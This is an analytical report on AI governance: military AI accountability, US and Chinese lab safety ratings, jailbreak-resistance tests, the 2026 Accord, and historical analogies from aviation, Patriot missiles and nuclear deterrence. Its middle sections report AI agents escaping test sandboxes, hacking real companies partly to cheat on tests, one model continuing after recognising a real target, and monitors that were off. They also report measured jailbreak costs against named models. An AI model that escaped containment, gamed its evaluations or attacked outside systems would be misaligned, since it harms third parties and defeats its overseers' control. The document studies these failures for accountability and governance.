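Anyone assessing a military's governance of AI would want its test results, its legal reviews and its records of who approved what. Tests should show how often a system fails in combat-like conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it. Legal reviews should establish whether the military could lawfully use a weapon at all. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to check this before they adopt a new weapon. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons under its own policy.

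Command responsibility makes commanders answerable for crimes by their forces that they knew about, or should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish. For AI, the records would have to show what commanders knew about a system's errors and whether they had time to question its output, which human approval alone doesn't establish. The Future of Life Institute describes the American use of AI to select targets in the campaign against Iran, and a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. When interviewers pressed Amodei about Anthropic's possible role, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's model, but said the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. An officer who had eight hours to approve 480 targets would still be making the final decision, but with only one minute for each, and how carefully the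 officer decided can't be judged from a developer's usage policy.

Auditors have found much more basic gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. If units test less because of Hegseth's push for speed, they will leave less evidence for auditors. China's armed forces publish little about how they test AI, so an outsider would struggle to compare how the two countries govern military AI.

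### The United States and China compared

Anthropic cites two findings in its *2028* paper to argue that Chinese developers take less care than American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

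The 3-in-13 figure counts publications, so it does not measure how many laboratories tested their models without publishing the results. Anthropic cites it as evidence of the laboratories' practices, but Anthropic competes with them and wants tighter export controls on China. Chinese regulation gives some reason to think that other laboratories did test their models. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public generally have to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. A technical document from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95% on prompts that models ought to refuse. The companies do not have to publish the results. However, much of this testing concerns banned political content, so it is poor evidence that a model would refuse to help with a weapon.

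The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published the jailbreak result in September 2025. The department administers export controls against China, so it is not disinterested either. But R1-0528 is an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can download to repeat the test, which makes this figure easier to trust than most others about AI governance.

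The test does not measure how much help a model gives once it complies. If the American models' harmful answers were about 12 times as useful to an attacker, their lower compliance rate would be no advantage (94 ÷ 8 ≈ 11.8). The gap in usefulness is probably smaller than that for most requests. Differences other than nationality also matter, since Gray Swan found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate, and an American one was the most vulnerable to prompt injection.

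Newer evidence is more mixed. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse weapons-related requests far more often than American frontier models. But in July, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for current harms, the domain that includes model tests, while Meta got a D- and xAI an F. Alibaba did better on benchmarks than the reviewers had expected and disclosed more than other Chinese companies about its models' tendency towards misalignment.

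All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, and none has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute thinks their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. Its reviewers described leaving the existential risks of advanced AI to government guidance as "complete passivity". To help the reviewers judge fairly, the institute gives them a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing. On this evidence, the three best American developers are better governed than their Chinese rivals, but xAI is not.

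### How a score can mislead

Once a rating affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to improve its paperwork. The Future of Life Institute lists changes that would raise each company's score "with relatively modest effort". Some are substantial, such as building a safety team at xAI, but others, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, could take a few weeks and change nothing. Reviewers can correct for this only if a journalist or an employee reveals what happens in practice. For example, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

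Disclosure can make an honest developer look worse. The number of incidents outsiders can see is

*S* = *N* × *d*,

where *N* is the true number and *d* is the share that the developer discloses. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and discloses 90% of them, while another has 30 and discloses 10%. Outsiders see nine at the first company and three at the second, which looks three times as safe and is in fact three times as dangerous. This is a practical concern. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents hacked into other companies' systems, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. If a competitor has disclosed nothing, it may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them or kept quiet.

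National and global incident counts can also make honest reporting look like poor safety. Fudan University reports that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in the latest count, but wider use of AI and better reporting could explain much of the increase. The *AI Safety Index* partly offsets the penalty for honesty by also giving credit for reporting incidents to governments.

A rater's own policy positions can affect its scores. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. The institute's index now has one indicator for whether a company has endorsed that statement and another for whether it answered the institute's survey. A developer that opposes a ban therefore loses credit for disagreeing with the institute. The effect is small, since the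 two indicators would make up about 3% of the overall score if reviewers gave equal weight to all ten indicators in their domain.

The panel's general outlook probably matters more. One reviewer leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Such views may be correct, and experts in AI safety tend to have opinions about it. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed or whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade. The strongest check on any rating would be whether it predicted which developers later had serious incidents.

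### What embedded evaluators and the White House Accord would add

Embedded evaluators could check many things that raters now take on trust. With the same kind of access as employees, they could read training records, find out whether staff had trained a model on the tests it would later face, and see how the company used the model internally before release. They could also check who can copy the weights and whether managers had overruled a warning from the safety team. They might notice an incident that the company had missed or decided not to report, which would bring *d* closer to 1.

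How much embedded evaluators help depends on the terms they work under. OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook, or may depend on the company for their income. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator. Evaluators also need the right to report a serious problem to someone outside the company who can act on it, because otherwise a government would know little more than it does now.

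The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, asks for a more ordinary kind of audit. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms, which set out four layers of control:

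- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
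- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A proper audit would reveal controls that existed only on paper. But the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and weak controls can pass that test. The Accord mentions cybersecurity as an area in which companies should monitor their models, but does not mention protecting the weights from theft. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

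The results may also be hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop the standards themselves. Two of them could each announce a clean audit after very different examinations. Financial auditors can compare companies because they apply shared accounting rules backed by legal penalties. AI auditors would need similar rules, and the signatories leave room for them by accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

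## Whether better governance has made anyone safer

A developer can have a good rating and still be unsafe. Showing that governance protects anyone requires evidence that a rule or control changed and that the change reduced harm. Researchers know a good deal about which rules companies have adopted, less about how hard the companies' models are to misuse, and very little about how much harm the rules have prevented.

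It is hard to tell whether better governance has made anyone safer because models become more capable while companies tighten their controls. Suppose better models triple the chance of a serious incident and a new safeguard halves it. Incidents still rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), and anyone who looked only at the count would think the safeguard had failed. Researchers can learn more than the count shows by comparing the same model with and without a control, or several models under the same attack.

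### How hard models are to misuse

The clearest measured improvement appears in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known trick to break one leading system's defences against biological misuse. Another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new trick.

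The developers' efforts may also deserve credit. Several companies had added layers of defence, such as monitors that check conversations as they happen, and had worked harder at finding and fixing jailbreaks. Greater capability does not seem to explain the gain. In a public attack competition, a model's capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. A country therefore can't expect its technical lead to produce good safeguards.

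Two systems are too few to show a trend, though. AISI's experts broke every system they tested, and they saw much less progress outside biology and in open-weight models. The technology site The Decoder reports that in 2026 they found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The need for six or seven hours of expert work might stop an amateur, but a foreign intelligence service could easily supply it.

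Differences between developers are larger still. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models in chemistry, biology, cyber and similar fields. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. It did find them for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of less than $300, and for xAI's Grok 4.5, at $58. The estimates are for a low-skilled attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so an expert might spend less.

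The *AI Safety Index* ranks these four developers in the same order as FAR.AI's test, which is weak evidence that its ratings reflect the strength of safeguards. But because the test could not separate the top two, the orders would match by chance one time in 12 even if the ratings were unrelated to safeguards. The letter grades were also a poor guide to the size of the gap between developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had a C, but one company's safeguards held while the other's were broken for the price of a cheap phone.

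An attacker who fails with one model can try the next. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the costs of breaking each available model, the attacker pays only

*C* = min(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ).

For these four models *C* is $58, and it would stay at $58 if Anthropic doubled its spending on safeguards. If xAI's safeguards matched the best, *C* would rise only to Gemini's price of under $300. This applies only to help that all four models can give. When only the leader's model has a dangerous ability, its safeguards still provide a head start. Governance at one company may therefore delay misuse without preventing it, and neither set of tests measures how many attacks such governance has stopped.

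### Whether companies keep their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on these commitments with 30 yes-or-no questions, using evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Scores were worst for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

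These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with excellent security that says nothing about it gets a zero. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models, and the others have good reason not to reveal their defences to thieves. The level of protection is therefore probably higher than 17%, but the White House could not have known how much higher, because it set up no way to monitor the commitments.

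The study also has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, but they might have done the same work without signing anything. Critics say Google broke one of its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report it had promised for major models (Fortune, 2025).

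Four of the six top scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) have since acknowledged that their models broke into other organisations' computers during testing.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them without many of the safeguards on its public products and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in a service connected to that environment, reached the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, largely to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests.

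In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and unauthorised messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what the team had seen in May. Agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company made its role public two days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), says that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told they were already gone.

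OpenAI took ten days to disclose the breach, after missing warnings for about seven weeks. It has since made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI's investigation also produced some of the best causal evidence about controls, because it compared similar models with and without them, which no company rating does. When OpenAI repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of 100 or more in some cases. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. These are the company's own results, and it had the benefit of hindsight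 when it improved its monitoring.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Because of a misunderstanding, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to an outside testing company called Irregular, was open to the internet. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

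The earliest breach happened in April, and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic began a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found all three cases by the next day. It notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two victims it could reach had not detected anything.

In this case, better governance by one company plausibly made other people safer. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search, which led it to warn organisations that did not know anyone had broken in. The sequence is well documented.

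Anthropic now blocks suspicious actions as they happen during its tests, and it asks outside testers to check that an environment is sealed, state its limits explicitly and monitor each run. But before the breaches came to light, it had already moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring and frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It later wrote that audits before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe.

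The training side of that effort may still have done some good. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This supports the claim that filtering out bad environments makes models safer, though Anthropic was testing its own product, and the attacks were simulated and harmed no one.

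Much less is known about Meta. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's breach to a configuration error, as at Anthropic. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model changed the victim's internal systems and that Irregular was again the testing partner. Meta confirmed the case after Mann's article appeared in The Information, according to Fortune (2026). Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) describes the company's statement as "very brief and vague". Outsiders therefore cannot judge how quickly Meta noticed the breach or how much it changed.

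Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May during another test run by Irregular, but this came out only in September, when Google confirmed it, according to Willison's blog (2026). In August the UK government's AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained.

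### Whether better-rated developers did better

The four companies in these cases are the four highest-rated in the *AI Safety Index*. They probably appear here because they build the most capable models, test them more for hacking ability, look harder for failures and admit more of what they find, rather than because good governance causes break-ins.

The number of tests alone could make a large difference to how many breaches a developer finds. Anthropic found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A smaller developer that ran 5,000 similar tests with the same risk in each would have about an 81% chance of finding no breaches, even if it were no more careful. Nobody can correct for this because Meta and Google have not published comparable test totals alongside their breaches.

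The cases are not independent either. Irregular took part in the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so those three cases may be evidence about one supplier as much as about three developers. Any ranking of the companies would also depend on what is counted, and a critic could reasonably call either OpenAI or Anthropic the more careless. Measured from the first intrusion, OpenAI disclosed its breach much faster than Anthropic did, but the victim had already noticed and OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings. Anthropic's models used access that had been left open, while OpenAI's broke through a barrier.

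Companies that disclose a lot also give their critics more material. Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained to Amodei that Anthropic had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions, including one about how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits inside the company during the past year. He also argued that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the breaches. These criticisms are fair, but he could make them in such detail only because Anthropic had published a long account.

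Even independent reviews have covered only part of the evidence. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the missed warnings in May and June, which are the best evidence of how well OpenAI's managers and staff governed the tests.

### What aviation's audits add

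Aviation has a much longer record of outside audits. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited how well governments oversee air safety. It scores each country as a percentage, based on areas such as legislation, pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. Africa has long had the lowest average score of any region, and one of the highest accident rates. The airlines' trade association, IATA, reports in most years that airlines that have passed its own safety audit have fewer accidents per flight than those that haven't.

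Neither comparison proves that the audits prevent crashes. Countries with high scores tend to be richer, and so have newer aircraft, better radar and longer runways. Airlines that volunteer for an audit may already be more careful. Following one country over time helps, because many of these factors change slowly within a country.

South Korean aviation is a good example. A Korean Air jet crashed in Guam in 1997, killing more than 220 people, and the airline lost two cargo planes in 1999. In August 2001 the American aviation regulator downgraded its rating of South Korea's safety oversight, which stopped Korean airlines from adding routes to the United States. The government reformed its oversight and regained the higher rating within months, and in 2008 ICAO gave South Korea a score of almost 99%. Korean Air had no fatal accident in the two decades after 1999. Outside pressure with a real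 penalty probably helped, but the airline had already hired an executive from Delta Air Lines to overhaul its flight operations, so the improvement wasn't all due to regulators.

South Korea also suffered a disaster despite its high score. In December 2024, a Jeju Air plane landed at Muan with its wheels up, overran the runway and hit a concrete-reinforced embankment. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. Airport oversight is meant to find hazards such as obstacles near the end of a runway.

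The comparison somewhat supports the view that outside audits work when somebody can impose a penalty, but it applies only partly to AI. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so investigators can calculate accident rates, and international rules require accident investigations aimed at prevention rather than blame. AI companies choose which incidents to publish and which days an outside reviewer may examine. Aircraft also change slowly, while an AI developer may replace its best model twice in a year, before anyone has used the old one long enough to know whether its controls worked.

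### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, military governance failed despite a clear technical lead. American Patriot batteries successfully defended coalition troops against Iraqi ballistic missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members, and on 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

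A British board of inquiry traced the Tornado's loss to several failures. The Patriot's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad because the designers had based them on missiles used around the world instead of those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery had poor communications with headquarters, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They followed their training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

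John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, wrote that tests before the war had exposed the tendency to misclassify aircraft. A crew that knew about it might have waited before firing. The inquiry thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

After the first shootdown, commanders kept launchers on standby to prevent a repeat, but no one checked how the new rule worked with the other steps. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how this led to the next shootdown. When a battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

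The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later noted that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, so even a very unlikely error would eventually kill someone. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, which happens to be close to Anthropic's rate of one bad run in 23,500. In both cases, a failure too rare to appear in a few hundred tests can be almost certain in wide use.

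This is strong evidence about cause because investigators could reconstruct each decision. It shows that poor training, testing and operating rules can lead an advanced weapon to harm its owner. That bears directly on Hegseth's strategy, which treats test and evaluation as a possible "blocker" to faster deployment. But the case does not show that the coalition would have been safer with a less advanced system, since the Patriots also stopped missiles that might have killed many soldiers. It also involves a single bounded task and a computer that followed fixed criteria. Engineers could tighten those criteria after the war, but nobody can yet list everything a frontier model might do.

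### Whether governance is mostly theatre

Sceptics argue that much AI governance is expensive and for show, with companies writing policies, hiring auditors and publishing reports without changing what happens in their laboratories. Several details from 2026 fit this criticism. Anthropic last updated its public account of how it meets its voluntary commitments on 23 July, the same day it began the review that uncovered its breaches. OpenAI's security tool worked on 27 June, but the people who read its alert let the test continue. Anthropic's human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments, so those environments stayed in use for longer.

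A safeguard that exists on paper can also have a large gap for years. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. This was a serious lapse in one of the best-defended areas at the best-rated company. Yet outsiders know about it because Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report, which suggests that the company does not write such reports only for show.

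Empty measures can also do harm. They take up the time of scarce safety staff and can persuade a government that it has dealt with a danger. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The objection is strongest against commitments that nobody monitors. Anthropic says that testing by the American and British institutes has "materially improved" its security, but a company's praise for its partners is also weak evidence.

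However, some controls have had measured effects that theatre does not explain. Safeguards raised the time an expert needs to get past them from ten minutes to seven hours, and raised the cost of an attack to $14,000, compared with $58 for a competitor's model. OpenAI's models also behaved very differently with the controls from its public product around them. In each case, the control acts on the model or its user, and outsiders or an experiment can check whether it does. The charge of theatre fits better where a control depends on a busy employee who can ignore it without consequence.

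It is harder to say whether the reforms after the break-ins will last. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI had therefore not yet trained the behaviour away and still depended on containment and alert staff. An outside evaluator could easily check OpenAI's 30-minute rule by counting the severe alerts, seeing how many led to a pause, and asking who decided to carry on in the other cases.

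## Whether a technical lead has made its holder safer

A technical lead protects a country only if someone uses it well before rivals catch up. AI has produced one fairly direct test of this. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything similar.

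### What defenders repaired

The best-documented results come from Firefox. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the browser's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of the April bugs. Mozilla fixed 271 of these in a single release and roughly 37 in other releases, and it rated 180 of the 271 as high severity.

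The fixes did not come from the model alone. Mozilla had already built a system in which an older public model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote and ran tests to check the possible bugs it found, and the developers swapped in Mythos Preview when they got access to it. More than 100 people then contributed code. It is unclear how many attacks the fixes prevented, since an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, and Mozilla rarely checks whether anyone could exploit a given bug in practice.

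Other open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have moved much more slowly. Anthropic itself scans their code and reports what it finds to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
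|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 99. At that pace they would need nearly four more years to clear the backlog. This estimate is probably too high, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it and some reports need no fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. False reports still take up maintainers' time, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that several maintainers had already asked it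 to slow down (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The number of fixes is disputed. Besides its dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger that lists findings one by one. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in that ledger. In September, VulnCheck reported 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Maintainers therefore fixed 15 flaws in about two months according to the ledger, and 208 according to the dashboard. VulnCheck has also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete. Outsiders can't settle the question yet, because Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw until its disclosure deadline passes.

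Organisations that used the model on their own code found far more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) counts at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on 33 reports. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the verified flaws. Fewer than half of the organisations said how many flaws they had patched, so the real share could be much higher.

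### How long the head start lasted

A group of unauthorised users got into Anthropic's Mythos model on the first day by guessing its web address through a supplier's systems, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Rivals took longer to catch up. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI may have needed only three months from Glasswing's launch, since by July its agents were exploiting previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face. This doesn't prove the agents matched Mythos Preview at everything, but defenders could no longer assume that only Anthropic's partners had such tools.

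By mid-November Anthropic was also publishing research on GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities. That month, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that maintainers would have 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before Anthropic published them. Anthropic made the change because a second model is increasingly likely to find whatever the first one found, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The head start therefore seems to have lasted about three months against the nearest American rival and perhaps seven against open-weight models.

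Nothing published so far shows that critical systems were safe by then. Power, water and healthcare organisations had little part in Glasswing until June, when Anthropic added about 150 members. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, and it makes hospitals and power companies safer only once they install it.

It is also unclear how much harm the programme prevented. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, by VulnCheck's count. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders fixed the worst flaws first, or that attackers ignore most flaws, as they always have. The case does show that a lead of a few months let a well-staffed developer like Mozilla make hundreds of repairs it would otherwise have made later or not at all. This also depended on a governance decision by Anthropic not to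 sell the model to everyone in April.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was an unusually clear technical lead, but it lasted little more than four years, from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. In mid-1949, the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

Spies partly explain why the American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information. On that estimate, perfect security would have prolonged the monopoly by only about two years. Stalin also learned from the American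 success that a bomb was possible and urgent, and he set up a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

The bomb contributed to Japan's surrender in August 1945, though historians disagree about how much, since the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan the same week. After that, the United States gained surprisingly little from its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade.

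In the late 1940s the United States had the technology to build atomic bombs but only a small force able to use them. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) puts the stockpile at nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was assembled, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Only about 30 bombers could deliver them.

The American nuclear monopoly may still have deterred Soviet aggression. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years of the war, yet the Soviet Union, with a much larger army in Europe, did not attack the West or shoot down the planes supplying Berlin. Fear of the bomb is a plausible explanation, but so is exhaustion, since the Soviet Union had just lost some 27 million people. The case for the monopoly depends on whether the Soviet Union would have attacked if the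 United States had not had the bomb, which cannot be tested.

### Whether nuclear superiority wins crises

Political scientists have compared many confrontations rather than rely on single cases. Two such studies, published in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization*, seem to contradict each other.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* covers 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He paired up the opponents and recorded each side's result separately, for 52 observations. He counted a state as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent, and as the winner if it achieved its basic goals. Superior states won slightly more than half the time, and inferior states hardly ever did. The relationship held after he controlled for conventional military strength and other differences. Kroenig argues that a nuclear crisis is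 a contest in taking risks. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can let the danger rise further, so its opponent tends to back down first.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked at more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, one state demanded that another change something, for example by handing over territory. Nuclear-armed states got their way about one time in five, compared with about one in three for other states, and Sechser and Fuhrmann found no nuclear advantage after controlling for other factors. They think nuclear threats of this kind are hard to believe because nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and a state that used them over a modest demand would suffer enormous political damage.

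Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers count. Suppose a country with 10,000 warheads warns one with 100 to stay out of a disputed province, and the weaker country stays out. Kroenig would count a win for the stronger country, because it got what it wanted. Sechser and Fuhrmann would leave the case out, because the weaker country didn't have to change anything. If the stronger country instead demanded a province that the weaker one already held, the case would belong in their data. They also include targets without nuclear weapons, whereas Kroenig compares only nuclear states with each other.

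Both results are fragile. Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 crises and count every confrontation twice, so he has much less evidence than 52 independent cases would provide. The United States was often the superior side, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its warheads from that of its wealth and allies. Sechser and Fuhrmann may underestimate the influence of nuclear states, because the weakest targets may give in before anyone makes a formal threat. Nuclear states would then be left threatening the stubborn ones, which would lower their success rate. The study tries to correct for this, but no correction can recover the threats that states never made because the target had already given in.

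The findings are compatible if superiority helps a state keep what it has more than it helps it take things from others. The years of the US nuclear monopoly fit that reading, since the Soviet Union kept Eastern Europe and the West kept Berlin. If the same holds for AI, a lead might help a country resist pressure but would not let it set the terms for everyone else.

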